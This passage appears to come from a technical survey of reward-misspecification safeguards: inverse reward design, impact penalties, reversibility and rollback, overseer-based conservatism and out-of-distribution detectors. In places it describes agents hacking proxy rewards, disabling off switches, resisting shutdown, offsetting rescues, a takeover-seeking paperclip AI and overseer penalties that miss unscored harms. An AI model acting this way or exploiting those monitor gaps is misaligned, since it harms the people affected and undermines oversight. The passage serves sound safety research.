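Suppose, as a simplified example, that each cell gives four numbers, with dirt at (1, 0, 0, 0), grass at (0, 1, 0, 0), a target at (0, 0, 1, 0) and lava at (0.5, 0, 0, 0.9). The fourth number was always zero in training, so its weight could be anything the prior allows. If that weight could be −10, 0 or +10, the fourth number could add −9, 0 or +9 to the reward for a lava cell. The robot is unsure about lava because lava differs from the familiar terrains in a direction that training never tested. Ignoring noise, three familiar terrains can determine the weights along at most three directions. With 50-dimensional observations, that leaves at least 47 others in which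 something new can differ.

When fewer numbers describe each terrain, a new terrain may have none that sets it apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the rewards it considers include a reasonable approximation to the intended one. In their example, terrain is described by its red, green and blue values. In pure colours, yellow is red plus green, so if targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red, any linear reward must value lava at the value of a target minus the value of grass. If a target is worth 10 and grass −2, lava is worth 12. Every reward that gets targets and grass right gives this figure, so the robot would be completely confident that lava is better than the target, and worst-case planning can't help because the worst case is also 12.

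### Sorting terrain into the designer's categories

Every robot did much worse when Alice's reward depended on the classifier's categories. Of the Lavaland results, this one bears most directly on the argument about reward-relevant features, because dirt, grass and target were the only categories Alice had in mind when she wrote the reward.

The literal robot failed because its classifier could assign only three labels, so each lava cell had to be labelled dirt, grass or a target. A map contains several lava cells, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the classifier had a fairly good chance of labelling at least one of them a target. When it did, the robot had a reason to drive there.

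They give a different explanation for the robot that used inverse reward design. It had to find a linear reward that would reproduce behaviour generated by a reward on categories, which were a non-linear function of the 50-dimensional observations. It also had to work out how uncertain to be about the linear reward. Finding a linear reward is considerably easier when Alice's proxy is itself a linear function of the observations.

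The result only partly supports the argument. With only the three labels, the robot could not have distinguished dirt from lava labelled as dirt. But the researchers' explanation suggests that the robot still had the full observations and used them poorly. Separating the two problems would require comparing a robot that has only the labels with one that has the observations and also considers non-linear rewards.

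### The cost of inference

Calculating the posterior takes a lot of computation. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ covers every proxy Alice could have written, and for each one the robot has to solve a planning problem to work out how it would have behaved in training.

The Lavaland experiments used two approximations. One replaces the full range of proxies with a random sample. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot works out what it would do in training under Alice's proxy, treats this as if she had demonstrated it, and infers the reward she had in mind. In this version $\beta$ becomes the number of demonstrations the robot imagines, so more trust in Alice's skill means more imagined evidence. The demonstrations still give no evidence about the reward for lava, because no route through the training map contains any.

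Both approximations require planning during inference, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a bottleneck. Recent work on demonstrations suggests a way around it. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a distribution over Q-values instead of starting with rewards. The Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The reward then follows from

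$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Getting from Q-values to rewards in this way takes a single step, whereas getting from rewards to Q-values takes a whole planning computation. Bajgar and colleagues applied the method to simulated highway driving, a lunar landing task and two Atari games, and theirs is the first method of its kind to learn from raw pixels while keeping a distribution over rewards.

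Bajgar and colleagues' method learns from behaviour, not from a written reward, but the second Lavaland approximation suggests that one could adapt it to written rewards. However, they train the network's uncertainty only on the states they give it, so they recommend adding states that the expert never visited. If none of the training states resembles lava, the network may produce any estimate for lava, including a confident one, whereas an exact posterior would stay at the prior.

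### Asking the designer

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good. In the table above, lava was as likely to be worth +10 as −10, but the robot will never drive over it to find out which. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid too. They expect the posterior to be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

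*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea. In its example, Alice programs an assistant to buy plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the assistant chooses a $6 flight with a stopover, so she adds a penalty for stops. The assistant then chooses a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one while she was adjusting the reward.

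Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was the best. To find out how Alice feels about overnight flights, Mindermann and colleagues have her choose between two flawed rewards. Both ignore stopovers, but one leads to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't normally want either. When she picks the reward that leads to the $8 flight, the assistant learns that avoiding a night in the air matters more to her than saving $2.

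The system picks the question it expects to learn most from. It looks for a set of rewards where it is unsure which one Alice will choose, but she would have little doubt. It can offer her a short list of complete rewards, or it can fix most of the weights and let her adjust one or a few, which might be easier to judge. Inference also takes much less computation when the question is small, because $\tilde Z(w)$ has to cover only the rewards on offer.

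In tests with a simulated designer, as few as five answers to small, randomly chosen questions gave better results in new environments than full inverse reward design. Actively selecting the questions worked substantially better than choosing them at random. The method could also infer a complicated reward, with hundreds of interactions between features, from questions about simple linear rewards. Mindermann and colleagues did not test it on people, who may find some of these choices hard.

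Overnight flights were available in training, even though the assistant had no reason to choose them, so a suitable pair of rewards could bring them into the comparison. But the training grid has no lava, so no reward can send a robot over it. The lava total is therefore zero for every reward in every question, and Alice's answers provide no information about lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest designing new training environments as well as new questions. They also tested their agents by planning with the average of the posterior. If the prior were centred on zero, this would take Alice's robot straight into the lava.

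*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general situation as a shift from training environments, few of which distinguish the true goal from a proxy goal, to deployment environments, many more of which do. None of Alice's training environments distinguished the two. Adding environments therefore helps more than adding questions, provided that some of the new environments contain the hazard. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats all of them as evidence about one intended reward. If even one of Alice's grids had contained lava, she would probably have noticed the robot driving into it and written a penalty for that grid, and the combined evidence would have covered lava everywhere. But someone, or a program that generates unusual grids, has to put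 the lava there.

### Telling people what the robot does not know

A robot could also ask about the feature directly. Merker and colleagues use a template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and then ask for new demonstrations. They tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out the task as it currently understood it, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature.

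The explanation raised the quality of the learned reward by about 2% of the available range on average, while the other two conditions lowered it by nearly as much. Watching the robot make its mistake was apparently less useful than being told which feature was involved.

These are small effects from a small study, and the participants had an easier task than Alice because they knew all four goals in advance and the explanation always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues also start from a list of candidate features, which a language model narrows to those people are likely to care about. A robot could name lava in a question only if "lava", or at least something like "unfamiliar terrain", was on the list.

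### When the proxy fails in training

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice's proxy works well in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop that assumption, since many proxies lead to bad behaviour even in the environment they were written for. They keep the proxy and add a learned correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

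where $s$ is a state, $a$ an action and $s'$ the state that follows. To learn $g$, the system trains an agent on the current reward and shows a person pairs of trajectories, one from that agent and one from a reference policy, such as an imitation of past human decisions. The person picks the better of the two. If the proxy ranked a pair correctly, the training procedure tries to leave its rewards alone. If it ranked a pair wrongly, the procedure prefers to lower the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

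Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues used to study flawed rewards, and on a small gardening grid. The comparisons came from a simulated person who applied the intended reward with some noise. After the first round of comparisons, no rival method did significantly better in any of the four environments. The final agents also outperformed the reference policies, but in the insulin simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse again.

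The correction depends on the whole transition, so it can penalise something the designer never listed. For example, the pandemic proxy leaves out political cost, but a person who dislikes the resulting lockdowns can correct the proxy without mentioning politics. However, the agent first has to do the wrong thing where the person can see it. The approach therefore suits simulations, where an agent's failures do no harm. It offers no protection against a hazard that first appears after deployment, the case inverse reward design was built for.

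Inverse reward design faces a deeper objection when the designer is mistaken about how the world works. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the designer confuses the switches, any reward that looks right to her will send the robot to the unsafe state, and any reward that sends it to the safe state will look wrong to her. They conclude that no single true reward fits both her beliefs and the real world, so inverse reward design has nothing to recover. They propose inferring what she expects to happen, such as which states the robot should reach or avoid, and asking her when this is unclear.

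The objection is sound for a designer who misunderstood the world she wrote the reward for. It applies less to Alice, who understood her training grids and was wrong only in thinking that the rest of the world was like them. Mechergui and Sreedharan also compared their method with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which violated the designer's expectations in almost every case. But this version used one fixed reward instead of a posterior, so the comparison left out the uncertainty that makes inverse reward design cautious.

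### Guessing what a new thing resembles

All these methods either leave an unfamiliar thing at the prior or wait for a person to judge it, but a language model can supply a guess. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to compare a person's demonstrations with ordinary robot behaviour and describe what the person seems to want. If the person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, the description might be "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When the robot later meets a new object, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that purpose. The robot treats a relevant object like the training object that played the same role, and an irrelevant one as a distraction.

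Amin and colleagues tested this approach on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. It consistently outperformed methods that matched objects by appearance or by similar names. Unlike worst-case planning, it also lets a robot make use of helpful objects it hasn't seen before. For example, a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class will pack modelling clay too.

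For hazards, the approach replaces uncertainty with a definite answer that may be wrong. If the language model infers that Alice wants to protect her lawns, the robot will ignore lava because it is irrelevant to that purpose. If the model infers that she wants to avoid unsuitable terrain, the robot will treat lava like grass, the only terrain she penalised. The penalty for grass is 2, so the direct route would be worth 4 and the detour 2, and the robot would still drive into the lava.

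## How do impact penalties protect things nobody listed?

Inverse reward design leaves the robot unsure about lava because lava never appeared in Alice's training grids. A vase that stood in the robot's path on every training run is a harder case. The proxy reward omits both, but by the end of training the robot has broken the vase many times.

Even a novelty detector that monitors every feature won't flag a broken vase if the robot routinely broke it in training. Suppose one indicator reads 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is intact. The robot broke the vase early in each training run, so the indicator read 1 in 80% of the training states. The rescaled squared distance, with a correction of 0.01, gives a broken vase a score of 0.2 and an intact one a score of 3.8, so the detector rates an intact vase as more unusual than a broken one. The detector would do better if it learned only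 from runs in which the vase survived. But somebody would have to notice the vase to pick out those runs, and that person could have added it to the reward instead.

An impact penalty compares the present state with how the world would have been if the agent had acted differently. This is a rough, practical way of holding fixed every attribute the reward doesn't mention. A broken vase counts as a change no matter how many the robot has broken before, unlike with a novelty detector, which compares the present state with past ones.

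Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The function $d$ measures how far $s_{t+1}$ is from the baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters.

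The penalty is weighted so that a robot can still make necessary changes. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, so a moderate penalty is enough to protect the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can exceed the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would prevent the robot from making the omelette, however large the reward.

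### Change compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes the world. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

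The inaction baseline avoids this by using the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for the meal. But suppose a vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent may then collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

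The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing on its last move. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. However, when an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase isn't broken yet, and by the time it falls, the baseline world contains a broken vase too. To catch such delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate both worlds forward with the agent doing nothing and compare them along the way.

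The baselines were tested by training agents for 10,000 episodes in each simulation and scoring their behaviour from 0 (undesired) to 1 (best). In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents with the starting-state baseline and either of the two more refined measures below scored 0. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but the inaction baseline lowered this to 0 when the penalty also covered reachability losses that the agent could reverse. A badly chosen penalty can therefore cause damage that the original reward would not have caused. The stepwise baseline worked well in both worlds.

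### Three measures of change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a far more powerful system in mind, such as an AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world to make more of them. They propose describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. The penalty is

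$$\max_w \, \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|,$$

where $V_w$ is the list of values the variables take in a possible world $w$, $X$ is the event that the AI is switched on, and $\neg X$ is the event that it stays off. If one combination of values has a probability of 0.32 with the AI and 0.30 without it, and no other combination differs more, the penalty is 0.02.

The variables that an impact penalty tracks don't have to matter in themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The penalty does little to protect a vase, because breaking it has no predictable effect on variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

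The next measure asks what the agent can still bring about. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\rho(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1. If it equals 1, reachability is simply the chance of ever getting there.

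One could penalise the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach. But that penalty takes its highest value after any irreversible change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(\rho(s'_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\, 0\right).$$

In the vase example, suppose the room has two rows of five cells. The robot starts at one end of the top row, the target is at the other end, and the vase stands in the middle cell between them. The robot can be in any of the other nine cells while the vase is intact, and in any of the ten once it is broken, so the room has 19 states. With $\gamma = 1$, the robot can reach all 19 while the vase is intact, but only 10 after breaking it. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 9/19, or about 0.47. Walking around it carries no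 penalty because the robot can always walk back.

The robot gets 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 per step, so the direct route earns 6 points in 4 steps and the detour earns 4 points in 6 steps. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty lowers the direct route's score to $6 - 0.47\lambda$. The robot therefore takes the detour at any weight $\lambda$ above about 4.2, although nobody specified that vases are valuable.

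The relative reachability penalty grows with each broken vase, but it soon levels off. If we ignore the robot's position, each broken vase halves the number of arrangements that remain reachable, so the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds about 0.001, so a robot that had already broken ten of a hundred vases would have little reason to spare the rest.

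Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the observation that designers can correct a reward after seeing a mistake, but cannot unbreak a factory's equipment. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue whatever the corrected reward turns out to be. Since nobody knows that reward in advance, the method uses $n$ auxiliary goals as stand-ins and gives the agent a total reward of

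$$r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| u_i(a) - u_i(\text{wait}) \right|.$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is the most reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in its current state $s$, and "wait" means doing nothing. Suppose one goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the vase is intact, another gives 1 per step while the robot is on the target, and later rewards are discounted by 0.9 per step. When the robot steps into the vase, the most reward it could get on the vase goal falls from 10 to 0, while the most it could get on the target goal changes by less than 1. In small simulated worlds, Turner found that randomly generated goals also made agents cautious, even though these goals contain no information about what the designer wants.

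Because the penalty takes an absolute value, it applies to gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. Disabling an off switch counts as a gain, since it leaves the agent more able to pursue almost any goal. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change did not. But penalizing gains also discourages an agent from improving things.

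### Green cells in SafeLife

Computing reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) therefore tried attainable utility in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It is rewarded either for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The green patterns that are also on the grid don't affect its reward.

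The green patterns correspond to the vase. The researchers scored side effects by how much the final green cells differed from those that would have been there if the level had run without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds 4 to the score. The researchers evaluated each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, so it had already seen the green patterns.

They also had to generate an auxiliary goal. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while the program saved pictures of the game screen, shrank them and converted them to greyscale. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, then learned to summarise each picture as a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The program spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained the agent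 on the game's reward minus the penalty.

The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

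A cruder penalty, for each cell that differed from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than attainable utility in two of the three tasks without yellow cells. But the agent earned less reward in all three. When yellow cells kept appearing, it wandered about and usually earned nothing, because a starting-state baseline also penalizes changes the agent didn't cause.

Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once, so measuring the effect on almost any one of them would reveal the damage. This doesn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one. Turner and colleagues also suggest that the penalty may have happened to guide the agent towards its task, since caution would be expected to reduce reward somewhat. The agents still destroyed green cells while they were learning, and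 side effects tended to increase when the researchers trained them on more levels.

### A goal revealed later

The idea of staying ready for a corrected goal has a formal version. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe a game between a person who knows the intended reward and an assistant who has only a probability distribution over possible rewards. At each step there is a probability $p$ that the person reveals the intended reward, and from then on the assistant pursues it. They prove that, until then, the assistant should act as if its reward were

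$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)],$$

with a discount of $(1-p)\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$. Both averages run over the possible rewards. $\mathbb{E}[R(s)]$ is what the state is worth now, and $\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$ is how well the assistant could do from there if it learned the intended reward at once.

As a simplified example, suppose the robot can save two steps, worth one point each, by breaking the vase, and there is a 10% chance its owner will later announce a goal worth 50 points that requires the vase. Breaking it gains 2 points now and loses 5 on average later, so the robot should walk around it. The robot doesn't need to believe that the owner probably cares about the vase.

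In the game, the assistant draws no conclusions from the proxy reward and stays uncertain about both familiar and unfamiliar features. An impact penalty can therefore protect a vase that Alice forgot to mention. An assistant using inverse reward design might break the vase because it could mistake her oversight for indifference.

Turner and colleagues also put the result in a form that resembles an impact penalty:

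$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^*(s_i^{\varnothing})\right] - V_R^*(s_i)\right].$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward, and $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state after $i$ steps of a fixed policy such as doing nothing. The weight is now the odds of a correction at each step, which is 0.11 if $p$ is 0.1 and 1 if $p$ is 0.5.

The resemblance has limits. The assistant's actions cannot change the baseline term, so removing it would leave the best policy the same. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another. The formula also has no absolute value, so the assistant earns a bonus for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent maximising its own abilities might stop people from correcting it. They did not derive any existing penalty as an exact solution to the game.

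Researchers tested whether attainable utility does well by the game's standard in two small grid worlds, where the agent learned its real goal after 10 of 20 steps. They compared the penalised agent with an ordinary one on 1,000 random goals. The penalised agent did better on 78% of the goals in the world where the danger was pushing a crate into a corner, but on only 49% where the danger was bumping into a pacing person. The researchers could not explain the difference. When the real goal was to finish the task without the side effect, the penalised agent did much better in both worlds.

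### What counts as a state?

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that did not define disruption by a list of features. With their penalty, nobody has to give the vase a value, but somebody still has to decide what a state records. If a state records only the robot's position, the room has 10 states instead of 19. All 10 remain reachable after the vase breaks, so the penalty is zero.

Attainable utility has the same limit, because if an intact vase and a broken one have the same description, they also have the same value for every goal defined on that description.

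Still, an impact penalty requires less from the designer than a complete reward does. The description has to include the vase, perhaps only as part of a camera image, but nobody has to single it out. SafeLife shows that a crude description can work, but that the choice of description matters. The agent did worse on most of the tasks when a random weighted sum of the brightness values replaced the autoencoder's number.

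A broad description has a cost of its own. If it records ants as well as vases, squashing an ant halves the number of reachable arrangements just as breaking a vase does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about and learning those weights from human feedback. That would help, but people would again have to tell the system what matters. (Some penalties instead use the values of other people who share the environment.)

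An impact penalty can also fail when the robot's model of the world is wrong. If the robot has an accurate model of lava, it predicts that the lava will destroy it and leave it able to reach almost nothing, so the penalty is large. But Alice's robot has never encountered lava. Krakovna and colleagues' program estimates reachability from moves the agent has already made, and their agents learned not to push a box into a corner after trying it in training. A learned model that treats lava like dirt will predict no loss of options, so the penalty won't discourage the robot from entering the lava.

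The designer could have the program assume that unfamiliar states lead to no other states. Krakovna and colleagues' estimate starts from that assumption and updates as the agent moves. A robot that planned with this assumption would avoid lava, but also harmless new gravel. Its caution would come from a prior, as in inverse reward design.

### Where penalties go wrong

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews problems with each part of the formula, starting with the baseline. A baseline of doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that such a baseline can also hide smaller harms. On a winding road, a car that does nothing will crash and spill the passenger's coffee, so a driving agent gets no penalty for spilling it. An engineer could use "follow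 the road" as the baseline for this task, but would need a different safe policy for every other task.

Offsetting is also sometimes desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel the penalty. One proposal is to return to the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent as long as its task stays done, so that it has no reason to undo a rescue.

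Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They would rather use a causal model to identify the task's consequences and stop the agent from undoing those, while leaving it free to undo other effects. This is promising for tasks with a definite end, but they leave the problem unsolved for other tasks.

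In a chaotic world, almost any action changes the future. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that tips a close election by serving a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits. They would not count this as a high impact, because any number of small events could have done the same. Their measure compares probabilities, so it ignores consequences that the AI could not have predicted. But an AI that predicts better will foresee more of them, and Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty for every action may then be too high.

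Penalties can also punish good effects and ignore how harmful the bad ones are. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions make the same amount of product, but one releases 1 tonne of toxic waste and the other releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. The AI will prefer the toxic reaction at every positive penalty weight, so tuning the weight can't help. An AI that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide would also have a reason not to use it. The designer could assign values to different effects, but could get those values wrong, just as they could with the original reward.

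The penalty's weight is hard to set. In the room with the vase, any weight above 4.2 works because the detour has no permanent effects. Suppose the designer uses the same weight for a robot that makes omelettes, and breaking the eggs counts as 0.5 units of impact. If an omelette earns 10 points, any weight between 4.2 and 20 protects the vase and still allows the omelette. If it earns only 2, no weight does both.

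Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the range of weights that make the AI both useful and safe may be so narrow that a single step skips it, or may not exist. In SafeLife, a weight that rose to 0.1 gave good results, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

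Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer. This would suit the chemical plant, where a person could immediately tell oxygen from poison. It would not help with damage that the penalty does not measure.

### Undoing damage and overseeing agents

*Learning to Undo* (2025) presents a method for reversing damage instead of penalising it. The method combines an estimate of how reversible an action is with a rollback step, the critical component, which restores an earlier state. In two benchmark environments, it reduced catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99% and earned 55–66% more reward than a basic learning algorithm.

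Rollback requires a way to return to an earlier state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested rollback and several other methods in environments that became steadily less reversible. As reversibility fell, agents, including those built for safety, more often ended up in states they could not leave. To check whether irreversibility was responsible, the researchers ran the same methods in environments with identical geometry but no irreversible traps.

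Computer files are easier to restore than vases. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the reports of agents damaging files, also built YoloFS, a file system meant to expose hidden changes so that agents can correct them. Their test tasks include a code-checking tool that deletes source files and a repair script that resets the user's settings. This approach needs no judgement about which files matter, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

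*Task Success Is Not Enough* presents a benchmark for office software that lists what an agent may change instead of what it must protect. This list is short because it follows from the task. Agents made unauthorised changes about twice as often when records depended on one another or on related records in other tools as when records stood alone or only had outside contacts attached. The benchmark evaluates agents but does not train them.

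*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes extending the idea from single agents to groups. The options to preserve would then be a supervisor's ways of intervening, such as restricting one agent while the others keep working. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet.

The most direct use of an impact penalty with language models comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Calculating attainable utilities for such a model is impractical, so they use scores from other, weaker models that act as overseers. For a proposed action $a$ and a cautious baseline action $a_0$, the penalty is

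$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|,$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of its own score minus $\lambda_t \Delta$. After each action, the system updates the weight by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises after harm and falls after safe actions, so nobody has to find the right value in advance.

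Overman and Bayati tested this in text adventure games with moral choices. Five overseers scored each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, the agent's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% with no penalty and 12.7% with a target of 15%, while its reward stayed about the same. A target of 5% lowered the rate to 6.2% but reduced the reward from 54 to about 40. In a coding test where the agent sometimes had instructions to do harm, the rate of harm also stayed close to the target, but the agent solved far fewer problems.

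Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, provided that the baseline action is harmless and someone observes every harm. Their method solves much of the problem of tuning the penalty's weight when harms are frequent and visible. They acknowledge that it doesn't suit rare catastrophes, because the weight rises only after something has gone wrong.

The proof also assumes that every action other than the baseline changes at least one overseer's score. If an action destroys something that no overseer considers, its penalty is zero, however large the weight.

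## Can a detector watch every feature and still be useful?

On Alice's grid, a detector that measured only target and grass could not distinguish lava from dirt, while one with an indicator for every kind of terrain flagged the lava immediately. This suggests that a detector should measure everything, but the standard objection is that such a detector would be useless because every state is new in some respect. For example, Alice's robot has never crossed this cell with its battery at 71%, the sun at this angle and a leaf on its left wheel.

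Thirty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways, so a robot that has been in a million different states has met less than 0.1% of the combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, a detector that flags every unfamiliar one will flag the lava, but it will also flag more than 99.9% of the states the robot enters next. A useful detector has to treat most new states as familiar, which means ignoring most of the ways they differ from old ones.

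### A hundred harmless features

Most detectors score features separately or add the scores up, so they do better than this, but their false alarms still add up as they watch more features. Suppose a detector watches 100 independent, harmless features, and each sets off a false alarm in 1% of states. The chance that a state sets off no alarm is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so about 63% of states set off at least one. To keep the total near 1%, the detector can let each feature set off an alarm in only about 0.01% of states.

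Stricter thresholds make hazards harder to catch. In the table below, every feature follows a bell curve under normal conditions, the detector flags unusually high readings, and the total false-alarm rate stays at 1%. A hazard raises one feature by three or six standard deviations.

| Features watched | False-alarm rate for each | Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of catching a shift of 3 | Chance of catching a shift of 6 |
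|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.3 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.7 | 24% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 4.8 | 4% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 5.6 | 0.5% | 65% |

Watching more features therefore leaves the detector barely able to detect subtle hazards, but it weakens detection of extreme ones much less. Lava is an extreme hazard because its indicator was zero on every training grid.

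Unlike the features in the table, real features are rarely independent, which can lower the false-alarm rate. If the hundred features fell into ten groups whose members always set off alarms together, about 10% of states would raise a false alarm instead of 63%. But real readings often have longer tails than a bell curve, so an engineer can't simply look up the threshold. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.01% directly takes about 10,000 normal states for each expected false alarm.

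Frequent checks also increase the number of false alarms. A robot that checks its surroundings 20 times a second, with false alarms in 1% of states, will raise one every five seconds on average.

One could instead add all the features into a single score, as the rescaled squared distance does. This needs only one threshold, but it dilutes a hazard that affects a single feature. With 100 independent features and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a shift of five standard deviations in one of them would push the total over the threshold only about a quarter of the time. Separate thresholds would catch the same shift about 90% of the time. (Li and colleagues found the same kind of dilution in image classifiers, where discarding irrelevant directions improved detection.)

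Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector that does watch every dimension of the state. Their method, DEXTER, computes many statistics from the recent history of each dimension, scores each dimension separately and averages the scores. It then keeps a running total,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A),$$

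where $A_t$ is the current anomaly score and $\bar A$ is its average in normal conditions. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a level that only 1% of normal episodes should reach. Because the 1% applies to a whole episode, frequent checks no longer multiply the false alarms.

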